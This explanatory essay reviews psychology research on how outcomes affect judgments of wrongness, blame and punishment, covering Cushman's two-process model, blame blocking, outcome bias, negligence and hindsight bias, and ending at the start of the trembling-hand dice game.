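The percentages also exaggerate the gaps between factors, because in a balanced design a factor's share depends on the square of the difference it makes to the ratings. Judged by the square roots of these shares, Jenny's belief changed wrongness ratings four to five times as much as the burn did, but changed blame ratings only about one and a half times as much. Her desire alone changed blame ratings less than the burn did. Changing both belief and desire affected blame ratings a little over twice as much as the burn did, which is why a failed attempt still received more blame than an accident.

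In a second experiment, Cushman asked about permissibility and punishment to check that the results were not specific to the first two questions. People can blame the rain for a cancelled picnic without thinking that the rain did anything immoral, so some participants who blamed Jenny might only have meant that she caused the burn. The punishment question avoids this ambiguity, because people do not punish things merely for causing harm, and the answers depended on consequences to nearly the same degree as the answers about blame.

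Cushman was surprised to find that Jenny's beliefs and desires raised blame by almost the same amount whether or not her partner got burned. Attribution theorists held that people look for a cause before considering intentions. If so, her beliefs and desires should have affected blame when her partner got burned and made little difference when nobody did. Participants also blamed Jenny a little for a burn she neither expected nor wanted. They seemed to be adding up two separate grounds for blame.

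The size of each share depends on how strongly Cushman varied the factor. Jenny either expects the burn or thinks nobody will get hurt. If she had only suspected that the metal might get hot, belief would probably have explained less, and if her partner had lost a hand, the consequence would probably have explained more. So it would be a mistake to quote 22% as the weight people give to outcomes in blame. It is safer to compare the shares within the consequence column, since the stories were the same for all four questions.

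The stories are also short, and they state outright what Jenny thinks and wants. Kupfer and colleagues point out that real wrongdoing is often ambiguous, and they suspect that mental states may matter even less when people have to infer them. Even in these stories, participants may have assumed things that Cushman left unsaid, such as that Jenny must want the burn if she expects it, or that she was careless if she burns somebody by accident. Assumed carelessness is a serious rival explanation of outcome effects, although Nobes (2023) found that outcomes could affect punishment directly as well as through perceived negligence.

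### Burned by a different piece of metal

In the third experiment the partner always got burned. Sometimes Jenny caused it, as before. In the other versions her partner let go of the metal in time, but then picked up a different piece of hot metal and got burned by that. Cushman again varied Jenny's belief and desire, and the third factor was now whether she was the cause:

| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Cause |
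|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 64% | 18% | 6% |
| Blame | 25% | 3% | 56% |
| Punishment | 36% | 10% | 36% |

Wrongness hardly changed. For blame, whether Jenny caused the harm now explained twice as much as her belief and desire together. (Belief's share of blame fell from 50% to 25% although Cushman had not altered that part of the stories, a good illustration of how these shares depend on the other factors.)

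The change came mainly from the versions in which Jenny was not the cause. In one, Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, and nothing else happens. In another, she tries and fails in the same way, but something else then burns her partner. Participants blamed Jenny less in the second version and thought she deserved less punishment. This is peculiar, because she did and wanted the same thing in both versions and caused no burn in either.

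Cushman argued that if the extra event had simply distracted people from Jenny, it should have affected wrongness ratings in the same way as blame, and it didn't. He is mostly right, although wrongness ratings were slightly but significantly lower in the third experiment overall. The new stories or the new participants may have made judgments a little milder in general, but the drop in blame was much larger.

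### One process or two

Cushman had predicted this odd result from what he calls a two-process model of moral judgment. In the first process, people start from a harm, look for whoever caused it, and condemn that person. In the second, they start from an action and condemn it if the agent expected or intended harm. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility rest almost entirely on the second process. For blame and punishment, people use both, and the two verdicts compete when they disagree.

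In a single-process model, people also consider causes and mental states, but they combine the two before reaching any verdict. Cushman accepts that, under any theory, people must work out causes and intentions separately. The dispute is only about whether they reach one moral verdict or two.

A fixed order of questions can explain only some of the judgments about failed attempts. In Shultz's rules, people go through such an order and stop if the accused did not cause the harm. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) likewise hold that people must establish that an agent caused an outcome before they can genuinely blame anyone for it. This would explain why Jenny gets off lightly when her partner picks up other hot metal. But people would then also let her off when nobody gets burned, and participants blamed her in that case.

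Suppose instead that people add some blame for a bad intention to some blame for causing harm. They would then blame Jenny for both failed attempts, but by the same amount, since she caused no harm either time. Neither version of the single process produces the observed pattern.

On Cushman's account, when nobody gets burned there is no harm to trace, so the first process never starts and people judge Jenny by her intention. When something else burns her partner, people look for the cause, find that it wasn't Jenny, and clear her, which can keep them from considering what she was trying to do. Cushman calls this blame blocking.

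The model may also explain why the case of the two drivers is such a hard philosophical problem to resolve. If people have two ways of judging the man who killed a child, they can feel sure both that he is no worse than the other driver and that he is worse.

### The poppy-seed poisoner

Participants in the third experiment might have understood "very much punishment" differently from those in the earlier ones. Participants had also judged several stories in a row. To avoid both problems, Cushman ran a fourth experiment in which he gave each person one story and asked for a prison sentence, on a scale from none through fixed terms to life.

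Brown and Smith are runners, and Smith is the favourite to win a championship race. Brown is certain that poppy seeds would kill Smith, and sprinkles some on his salad at a banquet. But Smith isn't allergic to poppy seeds. In one version he finishes his salad and is fine. In the other, the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is fatally allergic, and he dies.

Two hundred people judged each version. They tended to give Brown longer sentences when Smith survived, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .11). Cushman noticed that 34.5% of participants gave Brown no punishment when Smith died of the hazelnuts, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed. Because he had found this pattern by inspecting the data, he tested it on new participants, 100 for each version. This time 45% chose no punishment when Smith died, compared with 16% when he lived.

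Those who punished Brown at all gave similar sentences in both versions. Cushman took this as support for two competing processes. In his view, some participants looked for the cause of Smith's death, found that it wasn't Brown and stopped there, while the rest judged Brown by what he had tried to do. He acknowledged that this reading relies partly on failing to find a difference among the people who punished, and that all the evidence came from one pair of stories. Most participants sent Brown to prison in both versions.

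### Punishment for what?

A simpler explanation for the lenient answers is that participants understood the question differently depending on whether Smith died. When Smith dies, a participant may take "How much prison time does Brown deserve?" to mean prison time for Smith's death. Brown had nothing to do with the death, so the correct answer is none. When Smith lives, the question can only be about the poppy seeds. This difference would explain the leniency without any blocking.

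Prochownik and Cushman tested this explanation in *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions* (2019). They first gave each of 1,280 Americans one of 16 scenarios, half of which were about damage to property. Some participants got the original wording, and others had to consider "the complete set of behaviors and facts". Blame blocking appeared with both wordings, though its strength varied considerably between scenarios.

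They then repeated the poppy-seed experiment, announcing their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Among the 840 participants who had understood the story, 35% chose no punishment when Smith died and 18% when he lived, almost exactly the original figures. Those who had read about his death also said what they had taken the punishment to be for:

| What participants took the punishment to be for | Share of those who read that Smith died | Chose no punishment |
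|---|---|---|
| Sprinkling the poppy seeds | 56% | 22% |
| Smith's death | 19% | (excluded from the comparison) |
| Both | 24% | 43% |
| *Everyone who read that Smith lived* | – | 18% |

When the researchers excluded people who had thought only of the death, 28% of the rest chose no punishment, still significantly more than 18%. But more than half had thought only of the poppy seeds, and 22% of them chose no punishment, which was not significantly different from 18%.

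Prochownik and Cushman argue that the model can accommodate this, because people have to pay some attention to the death before they start looking for its cause. That is fair, but the effect is less striking than it first seemed, because a coincidental death had little or no detectable influence on people who were clear that they were sentencing Brown for the attempt. The comparison is also uneven, because only participants who had read about Smith's death answered the extra question. They answered it after choosing a sentence, so some may have been explaining a choice they had already made.

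Malle and his co-authors had proposed another explanation in 2014, that someone who judges both events might average a lot of blame for the attempt with none for the death. If so, people who said "both" should have given a longer sentence when asked about the attempt alone. They gave about the same sentence, if anything slightly shorter, and 40% of them still chose no punishment, so averaging doesn't seem to explain the result. It remained possible that people think the attempt made no difference because Smith was going to die anyway, or that the longer story draws their attention away from Brown.

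A German study, *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited* (Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2021), raised a larger doubt about blame blocking. It examined whether legal training protects people from the effect, since under criminal law an unrelated death should make no difference to liability for an attempt. The researchers tested 1,008 beginning and advanced law students, philosophy students and science students, and found no overall blame blocking in any group. They then tested 252 people who had never been to university. In a version of the allergy story, 20.5% chose no punishment when the victim died and 16.9% when he survived, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect did appear in a second story, about an engineer who tries to electrocute a rival, where the corresponding figures were 18.9% and 6.9%. Across all 1,260 participants and both stories, the average sentence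 was about eight years whether the victim lived or died.

The researchers had made the two versions of each story more alike. They had also asked participants to enter a sentence in years instead of picking one from a list, which may have made them think harder. The first change supports the idea that extra detail distracted earlier participants, but only imperfectly. Blame blocking appeared in the engineer story, even though both versions contain the distraction of a falling beam, which narrowly misses the rival in one and kills him in the other.

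For now, blame blocking seems to appear repeatedly with American participants and questions like Cushman's, though it may disappear under modest changes. This weakens the case for two competing verdicts, but it doesn't affect the first two experiments' finding that outcomes matter more in judgments of blame and punishment than in judgments of wrongness.

### Accidents and the brain

If people reach two verdicts, they should feel a conflict when they judge an accident, because the harm counts against the agent and his innocent intention counts in his favour. A failed attempt should cause less conflict, because there is no harm to start the first process.

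Liane Young, Cushman and two co-workers looked for this difference with a brain scanner in 2007. According to the summary in *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013), regions associated with mental conflict and self-control were more active when participants judged accidental harm than when they judged intentional harm. There was no similar increase for failed attempts compared with harmless acts. Experiments on distraction give a matching result. Kupfer and colleagues report that adults who judge stories while doing a demanding second task can still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judge the accidents more harshly than they otherwise would. Their judgments of failed attempts don't change.

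This asymmetry is some of the better evidence for the model, but it isn't conclusive. A person who weighs all the facts in a single process might also find accidents harder to judge, because an injury is vivid and difficult to disregard. Activity in a brain region that is often active during conflict also doesn't prove that two moral verdicts are in conflict.

Other brain studies concern the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others believe. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, a review, describes experiments in which the region's pattern of activity differed between stories of intentional and accidental harm. Participants with a clearer difference were more forgiving of accidents. Autistic adults showed no such difference. These results, like most findings about the region, are correlational. Stronger evidence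 comes from a 2010 study in which Young and other co-workers disrupted the region with magnetic pulses. This reduced the role of beliefs in participants' moral judgments. According to Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, the disruption consistently changed judgments of failed attempts but had inconsistent effects on judgments of accidents.

Later researchers used weak electric currents instead. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, randomly assigned participants to one of three treatments. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, another review, reports that participants blamed failed attempts less when the current was set to suppress the right side and excite the left, and blamed successful harms more when the current was reversed. The first effect fits the earlier work. But the current always acted on both sides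 of the brain, so the experiment can't show which side was responsible.

There is also a candidate brain region for processing outcomes. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, found that a network involved in empathy for another person's pain also encoded how harmful an outcome was. Differences between people in this network's activity predicted how severely they judged.

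Studies like these help show how people process intentions and outcomes. They are less direct evidence about how many judgments people make because, as Cushman himself had pointed out, people would have to process causes and mental states separately even if they combined them into a single judgment.

### Naughty or punishable

The model also changes Piaget's account of how children's moral judgment develops. Cushman suggested that children add a second process, judgment by intentions, to judgment by results rather than replacing one with the other, and that adults still use the first process when they decide on punishment.

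To test this, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues told 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair of stories, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks a mirror, and another boy throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The researchers asked the children whether each boy was "a bad, naughty boy" and whether he should be punished.

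Like adults, the children gave outcomes more weight when judging punishment than when judging naughtiness. Counting only each child's first answer, 53% of those asked about punishment said that the boy who caused an accident should be punished, while 34% of those asked about naughtiness called him naughty. For the failed attempt, 77% called the boy naughty and 56% wanted him punished. Four-year-olds did not distinguish between the two questions in this way, but the difference appeared at age five and grew steadily up to eight.

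The researchers then asked which judgment changes first. Older children were less likely to think a child who caused an accident was naughty, and less likely to want that child punished. Differences in naughtiness judgments accounted statistically for 98% of the link between age and punishment judgments, or 75% when the researchers used only the first story. In the other direction, punishment judgments accounted for less than 30% of the link between age and naughtiness judgments. This fits the idea that children first stop seeing accidents as naughty and then stop wanting to punish them. But each child took part only once, so the researchers did not observe any child changing in that order.

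The order of the questions provides firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random. When they asked about punishment first, 52% of children wanted to punish the boy who caused the accident, compared with only 30% when they asked about naughtiness first. Asking about punishment first had almost no effect on children's judgments of naughtiness. A child who has decided that a boy isn't naughty seems to find it harder to say that he should be punished.

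Two results didn't fit the model. Most four-year-olds condemned failed attempts, at least in the first story they heard, although they supposedly hadn't yet acquired the process that deals with intentions. In the second story the age trend reversed, so that judgments of failed attempts changed with age and judgments of accidents didn't. The researchers tentatively suggested that young children have an automatic dislike of certain kinds of act, such as pushing people, before they have a general idea of wrongness. They may be right, but this adds a third source of condemnation to a model that had two, and the evidence for it is mixed. In one earlier study young children mostly thought it acceptable to hit an animal that likes being hit, and in another they mostly thought it wrong to hit a person who can't feel hurt.

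Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson had proposed a different explanation, that young children condemn accidents because they assume anyone who causes damage must have been careless. In one of their stories, a girl drops a puppy. Preschoolers condemned her more when she had been holding it with one hand than when it jumped out of a secure grip. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues replied that in the second version the children may simply have thought the puppy caused its own fall.

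## The surgeon and the homeowner: bias or evidence of carelessness

Adults may also take a bad result as a sign that somebody was careless. This can be reasonable, because careless people cause more accidents. But people may judge by results even when the result gives them no new information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this with stories in which the reader knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

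### An operation with an 8% risk

One story was about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose chest pain had forced him to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

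The students knew the risk as well as the physician did. About 8% of such patients die however carefully their physicians decide, so one death is not evidence of poor thinking. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias, meaning that the outcome affects how people judge a decision even when it gives them no new information about that decision.

Each student rated 15 medical decisions, with matching versions spaced well apart. When two versions differed only in the result, students rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. Otherwise they gave equal ratings, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated successes significantly higher. Four of the eight thought the outcome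 had not influenced them, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

A patient's death might suggest that the surgeon lacked skill, and people in a pilot study did mention skill. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore told participants that the physician only made the decision, that hospital staff performed the operation, and that the physician knew nothing relevant beyond what was in the story. Participants who said that outcomes were irrelevant still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. They also predicted that the physicians who had made those decisions would be slightly more competent in future.

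Medical stories always leave some doubt about what the physician knew, while bets on a fair roulette wheel leave much less. In one bet, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 when he later learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when he learned that it would have won.

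Baron and Hershey also devised a case where the better decision led to the worse result. Participants imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the "mystery" deck. In one version, the student drew a red card from the mystery deck, then switched to the half-red deck and won again. Switching was the wrong choice, because the red card was some evidence that the mystery deck contained many more. In another version, the student drew a black card from the mystery deck, which was a good reason to switch, and lost again. Participants said before and after how willing they were to let the student choose for them. After the wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less; after the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The rest did not change.

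Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong has since repeated the heart story with many more people, showing 692 online participants one version each (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). Participants had to answer questions about the story correctly before continuing, including one about the 8% risk. Their ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. They were larger than in the original experiment, perhaps because participants had no earlier rating of the other version to remember and repeat.

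The new participants differed from the students in that only 44 of them said they should not take the outcome into account, and the average answer was well towards "definitely yes". The 44 still showed the bias, as their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. But it is harder to say that the other participants were violating their own standards. Some may have understood "the outcome" to mean the possible outcomes of surgery, which do matter to the decision. Others may believe that a decision is better if it works. If so, they disagree with Baron and Hershey about what makes a decision good, although their view is hard to defend in the case of a roulette wheel.

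Outside such experiments, people also seem to judge by results. Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it.

### What an accident can tell a judge

Baron and Hershey accepted that it is sometimes reasonable to judge by results. They distinguished information that only the decision-maker had from information that the judge shares. If a judge doesn't know how careful someone was, an accident can be good evidence of carelessness. As they pointed out, governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

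To see how strong the evidence can be, suppose that 20% of agents are careless, that carelessness leads to harm 1% of the time, and that careful agents cause harm 0.1% of the time. Out of 100,000 agents:

| | Number of agents | Number who cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20,000 | 200 |
| Careful | 80,000 | 80 |

Of the 280 agents who cause harm, 200 (about 71%) are careless. So a judge who knows only that an agent caused harm should raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to about 71%. The judge isn't mistaken to think worse of that agent.

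A judge learns much less from a harmless result. Of the 99,720 agents who cause no harm, 19,800 were careless, so the probability of carelessness falls only from 20% to 19.9%. A judge who praised every agent with a clean record for being careful would be making a bad inference, even though it is reasonable to suspect those who cause accidents.

Now suppose the judge has watched the agent and knows that she took every reasonable precaution. If she causes harm, she is one of the 80 careful agents with bad luck, and the accident doesn't make it any more likely that she was careless. If the judge already knows that an agent was careless, an accident adds no further evidence of it either. This justification for judging by the result therefore no longer applies once the judge knows how much care the agent took.

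However, it disappears only if the judge is certain. If the judge thinks there is a 5% chance that this seemingly careful agent was careless, an accident should raise that probability to about 34%, given the same rates of harm. Baron and Hershey accepted that their participants might not have fully believed what they read about the physician's information. Even a little disbelief could produce a sizeable outcome effect, although Baron and Hershey would still call this a bias if the reader had no good reason to disbelieve the story. Readers had hardly anything to doubt in the bets on a roulette wheel.

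### The man upstairs

Many stories used in research on blame give much less information about risk and care than the physician's story does. In one that Alicke and Davis used in 1989, Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although his wife and daughter are away. He gets his gun, opens the door of his daughter's room, sees a shadow move and fires. The shot kills Lawrence Drake, who turns out to be a burglar in one version and an innocent family friend in the other.

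*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports the original results. On scales from 0 to 10, participants' average blame rating for Garmess was 3.61 if he had killed a burglar and 5.78 if he had killed a friend. Their average punishment ratings were 2.53 and 4.53. Garmess had no control over who was in the room, so these differences seem to conflict with the control principle. But readers aren't told how likely it was that the noise had an innocent explanation, or whether a reasonable person would have shouted a warning before firing. The friend's death may lead them to think about both.

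Enzle and Hawkins repeated the experiment in 1992, but in half of their stories Garmess used a baseball bat. Participants blamed him more for killing the friend only when he had used the gun. Enzle and Hawkins concluded that a bad result adds blame only if the agent was already seriously negligent. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis disagreed in 2004, after finding a modest outcome effect with either weapon. It accounted for 7% of the variation in blame and 11% in punishment. They then tried a version in which Garmess was unarmed and only called out, so that he couldn't have foreseen the death. Participants still blamed him slightly more if the dead man was innocent.

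To find out whether negligence explained these results, Nobes and colleagues asked participants how negligent Garmess was, how much blame and punishment he deserved, and how wrong he had been. In their first experiment, 300 people, most of them British, each read one version. Participants rated Garmess as more negligent if he had killed the friend. The victim's identity affected these ratings more than the weapon he used.

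The outcome effect was larger when Garmess used the bat, the reverse of what Enzle and Hawkins had found. Nobes and colleagues suggest that their British participants found it so alarming to keep a gun at home that they blamed Garmess heavily whoever he had shot. That is plausible, but the three experiments produced three different patterns, so it would be unwise to conclude much from comparing bats and guns.

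In a second experiment, with 241 participants, Nobes and colleagues made the differences starker. Garmess now had a gun, a bat or no weapon. Either he killed the friend, or the burglar escaped unhurt and the police arrested him a few days later. When Garmess was unarmed, he called out and the startled intruder fell down the stairs, but the fall killed only the friend.

The researchers used mediation analysis to separate the part of the outcome effect associated with ratings of negligence from a direct effect that participants' other ratings can't explain. In the first experiment, the figures are the points added when Garmess killed the friend instead of the burglar. In the second, they are the points added for each one-point increase in participants' ratings of how serious the outcome was.

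| Experiment and judgment | Total outcome effect | Through perceived negligence | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: punishment | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.31 |
| First: blame | 1.12 | 1.68 | −0.59 |
| First: wrongness | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Second: punishment | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Second: blame | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Second: wrongness | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the direct effects on punishment and wrongness were small enough to be due to chance. The direct effect on blame was negative, meaning that among participants who thought Garmess equally negligent, those who read about the friend's death blamed him slightly less. In the second experiment, perceived negligence accounted for about half of the effect on blame and slightly more than half of the effect on wrongness. Most of the rest of the effect on blame was associated with ratings of how much Garmess had caused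 what happened.

The results for punishment were different in the second experiment, where more than half of the outcome effect was direct. Most participants gave Garmess a substantial punishment only if they thought he had been negligent and he had killed the friend. If the burglar got away unhurt, they assigned little or no punishment, even when they thought Garmess was negligent and blameworthy. So the direct effect mostly lowered the punishment of a lucky agent rather than raising that of an unlucky one. This pattern probably didn't appear in the first experiment because somebody always died there.

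Nobes and colleagues also describe a similar result from an earlier study by Nobes and Martin, in which a driver steers her car through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid sticks, 3.1% of participants sent her to jail, but when it hid two children, 79.8% wanted her jailed for several months or more. Participants thought the driver was equally negligent whether they had read that she was negligent or had read nothing about how careful she was. This is some evidence that people fill in missing details about accidents to the agent's disadvantage.

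### Which came first, the blame or the negligence?

Negligence ratings correlated with blame, perhaps because people blame Garmess for what they see as negligence. But they may instead want to blame him as soon as they hear about the dead friend, and then call him negligent to justify it. Alicke and his co-authors favour this second explanation, which psychologists call motivated blame. The two explanations could produce very similar correlations, and a mediation analysis alone can't show which judgment came first.

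Nobes and colleagues reply that they assigned Garmess's weapon at random, and that the weapon changed his perceived negligence and all three judgments. In the second experiment his average negligence rating was 1.31 when he was unarmed, 5.06 with the bat and 6.96 with the gun. They are right that an agent's actual conduct affects how negligent people think he was, but this doesn't explain why Garmess with a gun seems more negligent when the man he shoots turns out to be a friend. That difference could still come partly from a wish to blame him, and Nobes and colleagues accept that judgments and perceived negligence may influence each other.

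Their results also differ from those of the welding experiments, where outcomes affected blame about as much as punishment. The wording of the questions may explain this. Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserved, which participants could take to mean blame for the burn. Nobes and colleagues asked how blameworthy Garmess was for his actions. For example, a reckless driver who hits nobody is to blame for driving recklessly, but he can't be blamed for an injury because nobody was injured.

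### A flood nobody saw coming

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error known as hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey describe experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. He told participants how a story ended and asked them to guess how probable people who didn't know the ending would think it was. Their guesses were higher than the estimates of people who really didn't know.

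Hindsight bias can make an agent seem careless by making the danger seem obvious. Kneer and Skoczeń studied this with a story about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

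Among the 169 participants who read one version each, those who read that a flood had happened thought it had been more likely. They were also less willing to say that Ms Russel had had good reasons to expect no flood, and they thought her more negligent and more to blame. Once the researchers took account of participants' views about her reasons and her negligence, the flood had no significant further effect on blame. But about two-thirds of its effect on punishment remained after they took account of ratings of risk and negligence.

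A flood can be evidence that floods are more common than one thought, just as a red card is evidence about a mystery deck. It is much weaker evidence about what Ms Russel had reason to believe beforehand, especially when nobody in the story saw the downpour coming. But the outcome affected participants' views of what she had reason to believe at least as strongly as their estimates of the risk, which is hard to explain as sound inference.

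### Both cases on one page

Kneer and Skoczeń looked for a way to tell whether people are making an error or have a concept of blame that depends on outcomes. They argued that someone who thinks outcomes matter should still assign different blame when comparing two cases that differ only in outcome. If the difference in blame disappears in the comparison, people were probably making an error when they judged one case alone.

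As with the two drunk drivers, most people judge a lucky and an unlucky agent alike when they compare the two. Kneer and Skoczeń base this claim mainly on a 2019 study by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery. In that study, differences in judged wrongness also tended to disappear, but differences in punishment persisted more.

Kneer and Skoczeń found much the same with 84 people who read about two farmers, one with a flood and one without. About four in five rated the farmers' negligence identically and a clear majority gave them equal blame, but only 49% gave them equal punishment. In a second story, a man speeds through an intersection to test a repaired car. For this story, 90% of participants rated negligence identically in both cases and 86% gave equal blame, but only 48% gave equal punishment.

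Average blame differed significantly between the two farmers because a minority of people did distinguish them. A side-by-side comparison may also pressure people to be consistent, or make them think that the researchers want equal ratings. The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that most people, on reflection, regard an unlucky agent as more to blame, but it doesn't establish what people really think.

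### Making outcomes matter less

Few judges outside a laboratory have a lucky counterpart on hand for comparison, so Kneer and Skoczeń tried other methods. Some participants estimated the risk of a flood before they learned what happened. Others read both possible endings and then learned which had occurred. A third group read that an expert witness had put the risk of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows the difference that the flood made to blame and punishment, in standard deviations:

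| What participants saw | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One ending only | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| One ending, after estimating the risk | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings, then the actual one | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending and the expert's 5% estimate | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Both farmers side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk in advance helped little, and that small improvement may be due to chance. In the car story, the difference in blame was larger with this method than without it. It would also be hard to use in court, since people usually hear about a case because something has gone wrong.

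Reading both possible endings worked better. The flood no longer had a significant effect on ratings of risk or negligence, and it affected blame and punishment much less. In the car story, the effect on blame disappeared. A judge can always use this method without special information, by asking how the conduct would have looked if nobody had been hurt.

The expert's estimate also removed the significant differences in perceived risk and negligence, and roughly halved the effects on blame and punishment. More than half of the participants put the risk above the expert's 5%, but they did so about equally whether or not there was a flood. Kneer and Skoczeń think that courts should make more use of such estimates. But an expert who knows about the flood may also suffer from hindsight bias, so it would be better to use an estimate made before the event or by somebody who doesn't know the outcome.

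Other researchers have tried changing how people think about the decision. Nobes and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who relied on gut feelings showed more outcome bias than participants who deliberated. According to Aiyer and colleagues, people also showed less bias if they considered the decision-makers' intentions first. Nobes and colleagues recommend that judges decide how negligent, blameworthy and wrong an agent was before they consider punishment. They haven't tested this order on adults, but it fits the finding that children punished accidents less when they first answered a question about naughtiness.

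### Three explanations

If motivated blame explains outcome effects, a bad result should increase blame however careful the agent was. The unarmed Garmess is the best test, and Nobes and colleagues found no significant outcome effect in his case. Only about 80 of their participants read about him, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one Mazzocco and colleagues had reported. But motivated blame doesn't easily explain the roulette result either. Participants rated a stranger's thinking much lower when he lost his bet, though the loss harmed nobody else and it is hard to see why anyone would want to condemn him for it.

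Nobes and colleagues propose a more flattering explanation, that people are responding sensibly to new information. When readers learn of noises upstairs, they assume, as Garmess does, that there is a burglar. They have no reason to reconsider if Drake turns out to be a burglar, but if he is a friend, they realise that the noise could have had an innocent explanation and that Garmess should have checked. This would also explain why outcome effects shrink when people see both endings, because everyone then has the same possibilities in mind.

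This seems a reasonable way to learn, but it doesn't make the resulting judgments right. Drake could have been innocent in either version, and whether Garmess should have considered that doesn't depend on who Drake turned out to be. Readers who excuse Garmess for shooting a burglar have overlooked a risk he took. It is sensible for them to change their minds after the friend's death, but the two groups still differ because one of them overlooked that risk.

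Rational updating explains the effect of outcomes less well when people already have the relevant information. The physician's risk was 8% whether or not the patient died, and the student who switched decks after drawing a black card had reasoned correctly, yet the results still changed people's opinions of both. In the flood story, the outcome still had some effect on blame when people were given the expert's estimate, although their ratings of risk and negligence no longer differed significantly.

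If hindsight bias explains why outcomes affect blame, bad results should make harm seem more foreseeable, and so make the agent seem more negligent and more to blame. Kneer and Skoczeń found this pattern, and giving people a fixed estimate of the risk reduced the effect on blame. But hindsight bias can't easily explain why participants judged the physician or the gambler by the result, because Baron and Hershey had told them the odds. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, also treat outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects on how people evaluate decisions.

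The existing experiments don't cleanly separate hindsight bias from rational updating, since on either explanation people revise their view of the risk and then their view of the agent. The difference is whether the revision is justified. Some of it probably is for Garmess, because the story leaves so much out. For Ms Russel, hindsight bias seems the better explanation, because participants so readily decided that she should have expected a flood that nobody saw coming.

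Neither explains the cases with known odds. Baron and Hershey suggested that people learn a useful rule, that bad results usually come from bad decisions, and then apply it where it doesn't hold. They also suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In one experiment, participants gave more weight to arguments in favour of the physician's decision when it had turned out well. When the patient had made the decision, the outcome still biased participants' judgments, but they didn't give the favourable arguments more weight, so attention can't be the whole explanation. The idea that people overuse a rule fits the results better, but mainly because it is too vague to conflict with most of them.

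None of these accounts explains punishment well. People who think two agents equally negligent often punish only the one who caused harm. About half of those who compare the two farmers directly still punish them differently, though they can hardly have missed that only the weather differed.

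## The dice game: punishing outcomes when the choice is visible

Readers of the flood story had to guess how careful Ms Russel had been, so they could always suspect that she should have known better. In the dice game, a player picks a die whose odds everyone knows, and her choice shows which result she was trying to get. A greedy person and a generous person who roll the same die have the same chance of each number, so the roll is no evidence about the player. Anyone who punishes her for a bad roll can't be inferring negligence from the result.

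In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) used this idea to measure how people respond to results they know are accidental. They named the game after two imaginary gunmen with poor aim. Jon shoots to kill a rival and misses. Matt means only to frighten his rival with a near miss, but hits him in the heart. In Massachusetts, Jon could expect five to ten years in prison and Matt a mandatory life sentence. The two drunk drivers had the same intentions, but Jon had a worse intention than Matt and would still get a lighter sentence.

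### Ten dollars and three dice

One player, the roller, had $10 to divide between herself and a responder in another room. She did it by choosing one of three dice:

| Die | Roller keeps $10 (stingy) | $5 each (fair) | Responder gets $10 (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Fair | 1 in 6 | 4 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Generous | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 4 in 6 |

The responder could then increase or reduce the roller's money by up to $9, at no cost to himself. The experimenters carried out his decision in only one game in ten, so rollers had little reason to choose the fair die merely to escape a penalty, and responders could take the choice of die as sincere.

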